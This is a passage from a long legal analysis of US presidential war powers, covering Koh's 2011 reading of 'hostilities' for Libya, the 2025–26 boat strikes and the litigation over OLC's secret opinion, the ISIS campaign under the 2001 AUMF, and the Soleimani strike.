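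The emptywheel blog post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* recounts Charlie Savage's *New York Times* report that Obama had overridden senior lawyers at OLC, elsewhere in the Justice Department and at the Pentagon. One of them, Caroline Krass, had signed the April opinion that the bombing was not a war, but she thought it was hostilities and that the clock applied. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, agreed with her. Koh and the White House counsel, Bob Bauer, took the view that Obama adopted.

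The procedure was also unusual. According to Savage, the White House gathered the lawyers' opinions itself instead of asking OLC for a formal ruling, and Obama chose among them. He was entitled to do so, but the episode is a strong example against describing OLC as an internal supreme court. Its reading would have required him to stop the air strikes or ask Congress for permission, and he adopted a different one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee invited the lawyers who had lost the argument to its hearing on June 28, but they declined, and only Koh spoke for the administration.

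Bauer defended this kind of lawyering in general terms in a 2018 article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. He argued that in a true national security crisis, a president's lawyers may support a credible view of the law even if it is not the best one. The argument fits March 2011, when Qadhafi's troops were approaching Benghazi, better than it fits June, when the administration had known the date of the deadline for three months.

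Obama did not call the 60-day limit unconstitutional, which was the most aggressive position open to him. In written answers after the hearing, which Lawfare summarized, Koh endorsed OLC's 1980 conclusion that Congress may generally impose such a limit. The administration could therefore argue only about the meaning of "hostilities".

### Koh's four factors

Koh told the senators that "hostilities" had no fixed definition and that administrations had always applied it to particular facts. He argued that four facts about Libya together kept the operation outside the 60-day rule.

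Koh began with the mission. Since April 4, US forces had played a supporting role in a NATO operation, under a Security Council resolution written to protect civilians. Most of the American contribution was refueling and intelligence. He had not found this combination in any earlier dispute over the word "hostilities".

A supporting role does not obviously exempt US forces from the statute, because section 1547(c) deals with US personnel assigned to foreign forces that are fighting. Koh replied that this passage bears on the duty to report, not on the 60-day clock, and argued that otherwise lending a single officer to a foreign army would start the clock. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh had arguably defeated this objection.

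The second factor was the limited exposure of US forces. The Libya operation had caused no American casualties, and US personnel were not in active exchanges of fire, the phrase from 1975. Koh also cited the statute's wording. The clock starts when a president introduces forces "into hostilities," whereas the section on concurrent resolutions applies to forces "engaged in hostilities," and he took the first phrase to be mainly about dangers to the troops. This reading relies heavily on the word "into." The Pentagon was giving danger pay to the crews of aircraft over Libya and of ships within 110 nautical miles of its coast, but Koh noted that troops in Greece, Haiti and dozens of other places received it too.

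Koh denied that his theory ignored foreign deaths and said Qadhafi threatened Libyan civilians far more than NATO did. But his measure of exposure counted only Americans, as Krass's standard for "war" had in April.

His argument about escalation risk, the third factor, relied mostly on the absence of ground troops. He saw no significant chance that Libya would become a wider conflict with large ground forces or major casualties, and contrasted it with the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States had more than 400,000 troops in the area. He also argued that earlier administrations had denied that there were hostilities in more dangerous places, including the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, where US ships escorting oil tankers repeatedly fought Iranian forces.

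The last factor was limited military means. American strikes were confined to suppressing air defenses and to drone attacks on individual targets. Koh called the number of US munitions dropped since the handover a "tiny fraction" of the number in Kosovo but gave no count. At the end of June, US Africa Command reported that American aircraft had flown 3,475 sorties over Libya since March 31. Of these, 801 were strike sorties, and 132 of those had dropped ordnance. That is small compared with Kosovo, but it averages more than one attack a day for three months on a government that was at war with the attackers.

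Koh did not claim that any one of these facts was enough. He told the committee that if one had been missing, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn." Read strictly, his theory covers very little besides Libya. But he did not say how much each factor counted or set a minimum, so a later lawyer could rely only on the factors that supported their case.

Koh's testimony is least persuasive on the 1973 House report. He quoted its sentence calling "hostilities" broader than "armed conflict," then told the committee that the report gave "no clear direction" on what either term meant. But the report's next sentence gives an example of hostilities in which nobody has fired. That example is difficult to reconcile with a reading of "hostilities" that excludes missile strikes.

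Koh described the Congress of 1973 as reacting to Vietnam, with its hundreds of thousands of troops, massive casualties and no clear way out, and Libya had none of these. But Congress was also reacting to Cambodia, which Nixon was still bombing that summer after American ground troops had left Vietnam. Just Security quotes Representative Clement Zablocki, who steered the War Powers Resolution through the House. He thought the executive branch had really helped the bill by arrogantly insisting that it would bomb Cambodia for as long as it liked, whatever Congress said. Air strikes without ground troops were therefore part of the problem Congress had in mind when it passed the statute.

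Few in Congress accepted Koh's reading, though Congress did not enforce its own. At the same hearing, Fisher (2011) examined the administration's claim that the operation did not involve hostilities, in *Libya and War Powers*, along with three others: that the Security Council could authorize the operation, that NATO could add to that authorization, and that the bombing was not a war. The committee approved a resolution authorizing the operation for a limited period, as Koh had asked, but added a declaration that US activities since April 4, including the drone strikes, "constitute hostilities." The full Senate never voted on it.

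Koh had also cited congressional leaders who shared his view, including the Republican speaker of the House, John Boehner. On June 1 Boehner had said the administration was legally in compliance, but by mid-June he was warning Obama in a letter that it would be in violation of the War Powers Resolution unless it obtained authorization or withdrew. On June 24 the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. US forces stayed in the campaign until NATO ended it on October 31, more than five months after the resolution's 60-day limit expired.

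### The boat strikes

On July 25, 2025, President Trump directed the Pentagon to use force against foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on vessels suspected of carrying drugs. The order reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone aboard before attacking. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the strikes' legal basis, sets out this sequence.

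The first strike, on September 2, hit a small boat in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard. Nine died at once, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which represents relatives of two men killed in a later strike. The other two clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes until a second strike killed them.

Trump reported the attack to Congress on September 4, relying on Article II authority alone. The 60 days counted from that report ended on November 3. By then the military had carried out 15 strikes, killed about 65 people, and extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific.

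As the deadline approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. On the day of the deadline, a senior official explained the reasoning to reporters, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*. The official argued that "even at its broadest," the War Powers Resolution had been understood to apply to putting US service members in harm's way. In this case, the official said, the weapons came largely from drones launched from naval vessels, which were too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger American personnel.

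Only part of Koh's argument remains in this account:

| Koh's factor | Libya from April 4, 2011 | Boat strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | A supporting role in a NATO operation, under a Security Council resolution | Dropped: the United States runs the campaign itself, without a resolution |
| Limited exposure of US forces | No US casualties and no active exchanges of fire | Kept, and now the main argument |
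| Limited escalation risk | No ground troops and little chance of a wider war | Absent from the official's statement; US forces seized Venezuela's president four months after the first strike |
| Limited military means | Mostly refueling and intelligence, with some air strikes | Kept in part: the official called the strikes "precise," but killing people on boats is the operation's purpose |

OLC may have made a fuller argument in private, but its public argument relies almost entirely on the safety of American forces, whereas Koh had relied on four factors.

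The administration has a respectable precedent for relying on the fact that the boats' crews have not fired back, because the executive branch's 1975 definition of hostilities requires an exchange of fire. On this point, the definition excludes the boat strikes more clearly than it excluded the Libya operation, where there were at least air defenses to suppress. The official also cited OLC opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations, including one from 1984 in which Theodore Olson denied that the War Powers Resolution is a "legally binding definition" of the president's authority to deploy forces. These opinions help the administration less, because whether a president may start an operation is a separate question from whether it counts as hostilities once it has begun.

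Trump's report of September 4 is hard to reconcile with the theory. The government says the September 2 strike took place in international waters, and the statute's other triggers for a report concern forces in foreign countries, so only the hostilities trigger fits. The administration could answer that it reported as a courtesy, since presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution and avoid conceding that it requires them to report.

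Earlier presidents had reported similar attacks. Just Security lists Clinton's 1998 missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, Obama's 2016 strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen and Trump's own strikes on Syrian government targets in 2017 and 2018. In each case US forces fired from a distance at little risk to themselves, and by Just Security's account the administration treated the attack as hostilities. These cases are good evidence against the claim that the resolution has always been about danger to Americans. But treating the attacks as hostilities constrained the presidents little, because each operation ended long before the sixtieth day.

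Congress has stated a broader view since 1973. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, points to the 2019 resolution on Yemen, which counted in-flight refueling of other countries' warplanes as hostilities, and to the 2020 resolution on Iran, which counted the drone strike that killed Soleimani. Trump vetoed both resolutions, so neither definition became law, but majorities in both houses had rejected the idea that an attack must endanger Americans to count as hostilities.

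If the harm's-way theory is right, the 60-day clock does not limit any campaign that the military can conduct from beyond the enemy's reach. The low risk to US personnel also helps a president with the constitutional question, because Krass's description of "war" depended on that risk. A president could then bomb a weak opponent indefinitely without triggering either limit, and better drones would make this possible against more opponents.

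According to Just Security, the Senate's fast procedure for votes on ending an operation also depends on the word "hostilities," so the executive branch could call a resolution under it defective when the operation consists of long-range strikes. The Senate used the procedure in October 2025 to vote on the boat strikes and rejected the measure.

### An armed conflict without hostilities

The administration has also told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. In international law, that term means a war between a state and an organized armed group. Critics object that the administration cannot claim this while denying that US forces are engaged in hostilities. If Congress chose "hostilities" in 1973 because it was broader than "armed conflict," then every armed conflict US forces are fighting should also count as hostilities.

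Koh had faced the same objection. After the 2011 hearing, Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, quoted the House report to him and asked whether US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. In *Questions for the Record*, Koh (2011) answered that they were, "for purposes of international law." That qualification implies that the terms belong to different bodies of law. "Armed conflict" determines whether the laws of war govern how forces fight, and "hostilities" determines when a president must go back to Congress. A government might sensibly accept early that it is in an armed conflict, so that the rules protecting civilians and prisoners apply, without conceding that it is in hostilities. Chesney, who had accepted Koh's answer on supporting roles, thought Koh was struggling on this one.

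The reply is coherent, but it requires setting aside the only explanation the House committee gave for its choice of word. It is also weaker for the boats than for Libya, because the existence of an armed conflict with drug traffickers is disputed, whereas nobody doubted that there was a war in Libya, with armies, front lines and a bombing campaign. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, Stein, Kaufman and colleagues (2026), lawyers for the ACLU and allied groups, argue that drug trafficking is a crime and not the "protracted armed violence" that the laws of war require, and that cartels are not organized armed groups in the relevant sense.

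The administration needs to claim an armed conflict with the cartels because otherwise the military would be killing untried criminal suspects. It therefore has to describe the conflict as violent enough for the laws of war to permit killing on sight, but too one-sided to count as hostilities. A defender could say that the first test measures the harm that cartels do to the United States, while the second measures the danger that boat crews pose to US forces. That would make the positions consistent, but whether the statute's time limit applies would then depend on whether the victims can fight back.

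### The campaign and the lawsuit in late 2026

The strikes continued after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit had passed. An attack that killed six people on November 30, 2026, was the 73rd that the government had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The military did not name the dead or give their nationality. After another strike on December 5, at least 248 people had been killed, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). News organizations' counts differ by a few. Congress has not authorized the campaign, and no court has ruled on whether it violates the War Powers Resolution. Relatives of two of the dead filed a wrongful death suit in a Massachusetts federal court in January 2026.

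OLC's written justification, dated September 5, 2025, three days after the first strike, is still secret. Charles Young, a senior Pentagon lawyer, told senators that it came out of a working group of lawyers from the CIA, the White House, the military and the departments of State, Justice and Defense. Members of Congress have been allowed to read it, and Stein and colleagues collect what those members have revealed. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it runs 48 or 49 pages and relies on the idea of a non-international armed conflict. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, complained that it misquotes documents from the time of the Constitution's drafting and presents a theory of presidential power "completely contrary to the Constitution." Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, was satisfied after reading it that the strikes were "completely authorized."

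The *Washington Post* reported that the opinion also assures personnel who take part that they would not face prosecution. Himes thought that such an opinion, backed by a unanimous group of lawyers, would be enough "to tick the box for military officers" who wondered whether their orders were legal. An OLC opinion can therefore remove a practical check inside the armed forces as well as answer a legal question.

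The ACLU and two other groups requested the opinion in October 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and sued in December. The government withheld the entire opinion. The groups' strongest precedent was a 2014 appeals court decision that made the Obama administration release legal analysis behind the drone strike that killed Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen. The court held that officials could not publicly cite the analysis as authority and then keep it secret.

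Judge Paul Engelmayer accepted much of this reasoning on September 30, 2026. He rejected the government's claims of privilege for internal deliberations and for lawyers' advice to clients, because an agency may not withhold as advice a legal opinion that it applies as law. The Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026).

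Engelmayer left the government one way to withhold the whole opinion. A separate privilege covers communications that inform a president's own decisions, and it may apply unless officials have circulated the opinion beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes. He ordered the government to give him, privately if it wished, a sworn list of everyone who had seen the document and why. The Pentagon's general counsel had said only that access within his department was limited to cleared senior officials and their lawyers.

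The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order. It argued that circulation inside the executive branch can never waive the privilege, and that having to supply the list would violate the separation of powers. Engelmayer refused on October 27, calling each argument "baseless." By then the government had given him the opinion to read in private, but he had not decided whether the public may see it. Its release might not settle the dispute over the 60-day limit, since OLC finished the opinion two months before the 60 days ran out.

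## The campaign against ISIS from 2014: an old statute for a new enemy

President Obama began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq in August 2014 on Article II authority alone, as he had when he began the Libya campaign. A month later he announced a "comprehensive and sustained" campaign, which was unlikely to finish within the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. His lawyers said that Congress had already approved the campaign in the 2001 AUMF, and did not repeat Koh's argument that air strikes can fall short of "hostilities."

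### Five operations under Article II

In June 2014 ISIS captured Mosul, Iraq's second largest city, and within a week it was fighting about 40 miles from Baghdad. By early August it had seized the Mosul Dam, was advancing on the city of Erbil, and had trapped thousands of Yezidis, a religious minority, on Mount Sinjar without enough food or water. Between August 7 and September 6, Obama ordered five air operations at the Iraqi government's request. He sent Congress four reports on them, each within 48 hours.

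OLC approved the strikes in advance. Karl Thompson, its principal deputy, recorded the reasons on December 30 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Targeted Airstrikes Against the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant* (2014). He applied the two-part test from the Libya opinion and found that helping Iraq, a "strategic partner," was an important interest in all five operations. The other interests varied:

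| Operation | Authorized or announced | Americans at risk | Humanitarian danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erbil | August 7 | Diplomats and military advisers in the city | Not cited |
| Mount Sinjar | August 7 | Not cited | Massacre or starvation of the Yezidis |
| Mosul Dam | August 14 | Embassy staff in Baghdad, if the dam failed | Flooding from Mosul to Baghdad |
| Amirli | August 28 | Not cited | Massacre in a besieged Shiite town |
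| Haditha Dam | September 6 | Personnel near Baghdad's airport | Flooding along the Euphrates |

Krass had based the Libya opinion on other interests, but Thompson accepted that preventing a humanitarian catastrophe was an important interest, "at least in combination with" protecting Americans or supporting a partner. He did not decide whether that interest would be enough alone.

His best precedents were the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which President Clinton had justified mainly as a way to stop the killing in Kosovo, and the 1992 Somalia mission. He also noted that OLC had "never suggested" that preventing such catastrophes could not be an important interest. This is weak support, since OLC had usually relied on other grounds.

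Thompson also gave consent a new role. In the 1994 Haiti opinion, Walter Dellinger had considered the Haitian government's invitation when he asked whether the operation would be a war. Thompson argued in a footnote that the invitation fits better among the national interests, and he called the two-part test itself "a recent refinement." Under his approach, an invitation can be a reason to use force. For Haiti and Bosnia, OLC had treated consent partly as a sign that there would be little fighting, which was not the case in Iraq.

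Some of Thompson's examples of helping partners involved little or no combat. In 1989, US aircraft flew over the Philippines to deter a coup but never fired. He also cited Korea, where the fighting was enormous, as a precedent for half of the test, but took no position on whether that war had needed a vote in Congress.

Thompson relied on the absence of ground troops and the narrow aims of each operation in judging whether the strikes amounted to war. In his opening footnote, he set aside the larger campaign Obama had announced on September 10, because the White House had not asked about it. He also declined to consider whether the same five operations would have been constitutional as parts of that campaign. Obama was already preparing the new strategy when he ordered the strikes at Haditha Dam, but Thompson understood the strikes to be independent of it.

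This way of counting is a weakness in the test because lawyers who assess each operation separately can find that every part of a long war is limited in scope and duration. Thompson did not explain when a series of strikes against one enemy becomes a single conflict, though his footnote suggests he saw that the answer might matter.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day period, counted from the report of August 8, would have ended on October 7. By then the administration was relying on statutes, including the 2001 AUMF, in which Congress had stated that the law counts as specific authorization under the Resolution.

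### The words of the 2001 AUMF

Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force," but it tied that broad grant to a particular event and a particular enemy. The operative sentence contains three links:

- The authorization concerns the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001.
- The enemy consists of the "nations, organizations, or persons" that the president determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" those attacks, or that harbored the people responsible.
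- The purpose is to prevent "future acts of international terrorism against the United States" by that same enemy.

The 2001 AUMF lets the president decide who was responsible for the September 11 attacks, which gives him considerable room. But he is supposed to decide only who had a part in the attacks or sheltered those who did, and the text does not mention terrorists in general. Al-Qaeda plainly qualified, as did the Taliban, which had let al-Qaeda operate from Afghanistan. Many members of Congress believed they were approving force only against those with an actual connection to the attacks, according to *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026).

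Congress set no end date and no geographic limit. It also said nothing about groups that might join al-Qaeda later.

### How "associated forces" entered the law

Executive branch lawyers filled that gap with the term "associated forces," which does not appear in the statute. The term became established largely through lawsuits in which prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenged the government's power to hold them.

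In March 2009, the Justice Department told a court that the AUMF allowed it to detain anyone who was part of, or substantially supported, the Taliban, al-Qaeda or "associated forces" fighting the United States or its coalition partners. The department reasoned that detaining enemy fighters is part of using force against them, and that the international law of war should guide how far the power extends. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted this interpretation. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, Congress affirmed the power to detain the same categories of people.

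The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) concluded from this history that all three branches had accepted the use of force against associated forces. The courts and Congress had been addressing detention, and neither had approved a list of new enemies to attack. Still, the inference is reasonable. Congress described detention as part of the president's authority to use force, and it makes little sense to hold someone as an enemy fighter if the country is not fighting that person's group. A harder question is who decides which groups qualify as associated forces.

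Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the executive branch's definition of an associated force in a 2012 speech. It must be an organized, armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is a "co-belligerent" with al-Qaeda against the United States or its coalition partners. Sharing al-Qaeda's ideology or committing terrorist acts is not enough. The 2016 report applied the same conditions to groups that had joined the Taliban. Just Security's *Highlights From DOD General Council Stephen Preston's ASIL Speech* described the administration's idea of an associated force as "quite limited."

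The definition excludes many groups, but executive branch officials apply it using largely secret intelligence and can add groups to their list. In April 2015 the Pentagon's public list covered individual members of al-Qaeda in Somalia. By December 2016 it covered all of al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, because the group had pledged loyalty to al-Qaeda and attacked Americans in East Africa. The White House added that if a group was not on the list, that did not mean the government had finally decided it lacked authority to attack that group.

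Before the ISIS campaign, Open Society Foundations' *After the AUMF* (2013) reported a consensus that the most serious threats increasingly came from people Congress had not authorized force against in 2001. Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith and two colleagues proposed a new law with general criteria for fighting future terrorist groups. Obama, by contrast, said in a May 2013 speech that he hoped to refine the 2001 AUMF and ultimately repeal it.

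### From al-Qaeda in Iraq to ISIS

Sixteen months later he was relying on it for a new campaign. Stephen Preston, Johnson's successor at the Pentagon, defended this in an April 2015 speech to international lawyers, published as the Department of Defense's *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force*. The White House repeated his argument almost word for word in 2016. It has four steps:

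1. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who had known Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and Pakistan before September 11, led a group that began a series of terrorist attacks in Iraq in 2003. In 2004 he pledged the group's allegiance to bin Laden, who endorsed him as al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq. The group became known as al-Qaeda in Iraq, and from then on the 2001 AUMF covered it.
2. US forces fought the group from 2004 until they left Iraq in 2011. It later changed its name and expanded into Syria, but it never stopped plotting against Americans, and it murdered American hostages.
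3. In 2014 ISIS and al-Qaeda's leaders split. ISIS nevertheless continued the war it had joined in 2004, claimed to be bin Laden's true heir, and won over some members of groups aligned with al-Qaeda.
4. The president therefore kept the authority he already had. Otherwise, Preston argued, an enemy could remove itself from the statute "by splintering into rival factions" while fighting the same war.

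Preston denied that this reading expanded the president's power, saying it had brought "zero" new terrorist groups under the statute.

Preston argued that a group the AUMF once covered remains covered as long as it continues the same fight. His argument did not require showing that ISIS was an associated force in 2014, which would have been difficult under Johnson's definition because ISIS was no longer fighting alongside al-Qaeda.

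### Rivals, successors and the missing end point

When the administration announced its position, two prominent experts on the statute found it implausible. Chesney said that the AUMF "requires a nexus to al Qaeda or associated forces" and that the breakup made that link hard to argue, according to Reason (2014). Goldsmith, a former head of OLC, predicted that the administration would face more criticism than it realized. He still held this view in 2021, when he told the House of Representatives that the Islamic State "is not associated with either" al-Qaeda or the Taliban.

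Preston's point about splintering is the best answer to this objection. If half of al-Qaeda had taken a new name in 2002 and continued to attack Americans, few people would have thought Congress had to vote again. The answer is less convincing for a group that has its own leader, its own state-building project and a violent feud with the organization it left. Preston's case relies entirely on ISIS's past, since he conceded that "we would be having a different conversation" if the group had first appeared in 2014 with only the ties to al-Qaeda that it had by then.

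ISIS did not exist in anything like its later form in 2001, and Preston did not suggest that Zarqawi had helped with the September 11 attacks. The link to the statute's text runs from the attacks to al-Qaeda, then to the group that joined al-Qaeda in 2004, and then to ISIS. Only the first step comes from the words Congress passed.

The years of combat between 2004 and 2011 are also weaker evidence than they seem. By Preston's own account, US forces were then also fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq under a separate 2002 AUMF for Iraq. Congress had little reason to ask whether the 2001 law covered the group, because the fighting could continue under the 2002 law either way.

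Another objection is that Preston's theory has no clear limit. By the end of 2016, US forces were bombing ISIS in Libya and fighting it in Afghanistan, and the White House treated ISIS as one organization under the AUMF wherever it operated. On that view, a local militia could be covered by a statute about September 11 because it declared allegiance to ISIS, even if it had never dealt with al-Qaeda.

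Preston described some limits. A group could leave the fight by renouncing violence against the United States, and the wider conflict would end once al-Qaeda had lost so many leaders and members that it could no longer attempt a strategic attack. These limits are real, but the executive branch alone decides when they apply. Courts dismissed *Smith v. Obama*, a soldier's lawsuit over the ISIS campaign, without ruling on whether the campaign was legal.

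### Congress pays but does not vote

The administration's best evidence that Congress agreed was that it funded the campaign. Soon after Obama announced the campaign, he requested and received $5.6 billion for specified operations against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Congress later added about $5 billion, nearly all in the amounts and categories he had requested. It also approved weapons and other aid for local forces fighting ISIS, and required regular reports on the campaign's costs and progress.

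Section 1547 bars inferring authorization from spending, but the White House made a more careful claim in 2016 than OLC had made for Kosovo. It argued that Congress knew which statutes the president was relying on and had supported his interpretation of them by funding the campaign. It did not treat the funding as a new authorization.

This evidence is stronger than the Kosovo spending law because Congress funded the campaign over two annual budget cycles, after it had time to study the legal theory, and because the administration could point to an existing AUMF. But, as with Kosovo, members could have voted for the money without accepting the theory.

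In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a draft AUMF against ISIS and "associated persons or forces," according to The Intercept (2015). It would have expired after three years. It set no geographic limits and excluded long-term, large-scale ground combat, though Obama's letter allowed for rescues and special operations. Congress never enacted the draft.

Preston said that Obama already had the authority he was asking for and wanted a vote to show allies, enemies and US troops that the country was united. He also hoped that a statute written for ISIS would define the conflict better than one from 2001. Critics can say that a president who asks for authority probably needs it, but Preston's explanation is plausible, since presidents often seek votes they believe they can do without. The refusal to pass the draft did Obama no harm, because his lawyers had already said that the campaign could continue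 without it.

The dispute was not only between supporters and opponents of presidential power. On the day of Obama's proposal, even Koh said the administration was on shaky legal ground in tying the ISIS strikes to the 2001 law.

The theory is strongest for the former al-Qaeda in Iraq, fighting in Iraq and Syria, the two countries for which Congress specifically provided money. It is much weaker for affiliates elsewhere that joined ISIS after its split from al-Qaeda. The administration's lawyers did not draw that distinction, and Congress did not require them to do so.

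*Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith 2016) calls the AUMF's transformation "one of the most remarkable legal developments" in American public law this century. It also finds that the administration tended to read unsettled international law in ways that preserved the president's flexibility under the statute. Vladeck's *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* assigns much of the responsibility to Congress, which left the text unchanged while presidents of both parties applied it to groups less and less connected to al-Qaeda.

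### The 2002 Iraq AUMF and the killing of Qassem Soleimani

The administration also cited a second statute as authority for fighting ISIS. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, Congress had authorized force to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq," which then meant Saddam Hussein's government. Preston argued that the law had always covered two related goals as well, helping to establish a stable, democratic Iraq and dealing with terrorist threats from Iraq. He concluded that it authorized strikes on ISIS in Iraq and, where necessary to achieve those goals, in Syria.

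This reading replaced a threat posed by Iraq with a threat located in Iraq. The executive branch could point to years of practice, since US forces had stayed to fight insurgents after Saddam's fall in 2003, and Congress had funded them. But by 2014 US forces had been gone for almost three years, and a law passed to confront Saddam's government was being used to defend a later Iraqi government that had asked for American help.

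In 2020 President Trump's lawyers applied the statute to a general from neighboring Iran. On January 2 a US drone strike near Baghdad's airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Qods Force, the part of Iran's military that supports militias abroad. Militias backed by the force had been firing rockets at bases in Iraq, and on December 27 one of these militias killed an American contractor. US forces bombed that militia, and its supporters then attacked the US embassy in Baghdad.

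Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), explained the legal basis for the strike in *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020). The Justice Department released a heavily redacted copy on July 16, 2021, according to Anderson's *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike* (2021).

Engel relied on Article II first. He wrote that the strike aimed, among other things, to protect US personnel and deter Iran, and that senior officials had concluded Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for more attacks. His precedents included the 1986 bombing of Libya and the 1993 missile strikes on Iraq, which followed evidence that Iraq had tried to assassinate former president George H. W. Bush.

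Operations to protect Americans are the easiest kind for OLC to justify, but Engel still thought he had to ask whether this one might lead to war. Iran had many ballistic missiles, as well as naval mines and anti-ship missiles. Engel considered how Iran might retaliate, which was more realistic than Krass's focus on ground troops in 2011.

Engel's answer depended on a forecast by the president's own advisers, who thought killing Soleimani was unlikely to cause a full-scale war and might even calm the conflict. He accepted this forecast and concluded that the president could reasonably expect the hostilities "directly resulting from the strike" to stay below the level of war.

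On January 7 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq, injuring US personnel but killing nobody. Engel wrote two months later that these events appeared to confirm that the forecast had been reasonable. They are weak confirmation, because a careless forecast can still turn out right, and missiles landing on occupied bases could easily have killed enough Americans to lead to another round of strikes. In a letter to the attorney general, Senator Durbin cited the attack as evidence that the risk of escalation had been significant and predictable.

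Engel then cited the 2002 AUMF as an additional basis for the strike. He wrote that the threats it covers could come from militias and other armed groups as well as from Iraq's government, and that the strike addressed only Soleimani's presence in Iraq and his direction of militias there. Preston had used the same interpretation against a terrorist group that controlled much of Iraq, and Engel extended it to a senior officer of a foreign state.

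The extension is difficult to defend. If a foreign officer falls within the statute because he visits Iraq, the target's location matters more than the enemy Congress had in mind. The strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the deputy chairman of Iraq's Popular Mobilization Committee, which fits poorly with the goal of supporting a stable Iraq. Durbin notes that majorities in both houses rejected the idea that the 2002 law applied to Iran. Trump's 2020 veto kept that rejection from becoming law.

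Two years after the Soleimani strike, Just Security's *Time for the Biden Administration to Disavow the Dangerous Soleimani Legal Opinions* warned that the opinions "lie ready to be used by future presidents."

### What remains in force, and how much it matters

Congress has since repealed the 2002 AUMF, the basis for Engel's second argument. In September 2025 the House voted 261 to 167 to repeal it along with the 1991 AUMF for the Gulf War (Common Dreams, 2025). All the Democrats and 49 Republicans voted for the repeal, which became law in December as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It does not affect Engel's Article II argument, which did not depend on either statute.

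The 2001 AUMF is still in force in late 2026. According to the National Constitution Center's *Looking back*, the government cites it for detention at Guantanamo Bay and for military operations in Nigeria, Iraq and Syria. Attempts to replace it have failed. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, proposed a narrower law limited to preapproved "terrorist hot spots," but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the proposal gained little support. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the statute beyond any reasonable interpretation to wage an open-ended worldwide war.

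Goldsmith disagrees about how much the 2001 AUMF still matters. In a September 2026 article, 25 years after Congress passed the statute, he wrote that its importance "has dimmed." He gives four reasons: the United States holds few detainees, some terrorist threats have faded, presidents have developed strong Article II theories to use instead, and Congress has quietly managed the conflict through other laws. Five years earlier, he had told the House that the statute was the central legal basis for the "vast majority" of uses of force against Islamist terrorists.

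Goldsmith (2021) and a co-author had already made this point about Article II in the *New York Times*, arguing that narrowing the old authorizations would leave the president free to fight almost anywhere. Their example was President Joe Biden's strike of February 25, 2021, on Iranian-backed militias in eastern Syria, which he justified under Article II alone. In the Congressional Research Service's more neutral description, when the 2001 AUMF does not seem to fit an operation, executive branch lawyers consider whether the president's own powers, as they interpret them, might authorize it.

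Events since 2021 largely support Goldsmith. Trump's administration has carried out the boat strikes without claiming congressional authorization. If a president can do that, repealing the 2001 AUMF would not prevent him from ordering a strike on a terrorist camp the next day.

But Goldsmith's argument works better for starting an operation than for continuing one. An AUMF removes both the 60-day clock and the need to show that a conflict will stay short of war. The ISIS campaign lasted years and involved ground forces in Iraq and Syria. To fight it under Article II, Obama's lawyers would have had to treat it as many small operations, as Thompson did for its first month, or deny that it amounted to hostilities. The harm's-way theory from the boat strikes would help with drones but not with ground troops. The 2001 AUMF therefore remains useful to a president for long ground campaigns, until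 executive branch lawyers find a way to justify them under Article II.

The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force does not cover an enemy with no plausible connection to al-Qaeda. The Syrian government was fighting both al-Qaeda and ISIS, so when Trump decided to bomb its chemical weapons facilities in April 2018, his lawyers had to rely on Article II of the Constitution.

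## Syria, April 2018: a strike to destroy a weapons program

Trump had attacked Syria's government once before. On April 4, 2017, Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later, two US destroyers in the Mediterranean fired 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Shayrat airfield, according to *Statement from Pentagon Spokesman Capt. Jeff Davis on U.S. strike in Syria*. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Syria* (2017), Trump wrote that he wanted to weaken Syria's ability to carry out chemical attacks and to dissuade it from "using or proliferating" such weapons. He cited only his constitutional powers, and the administration published no legal analysis.

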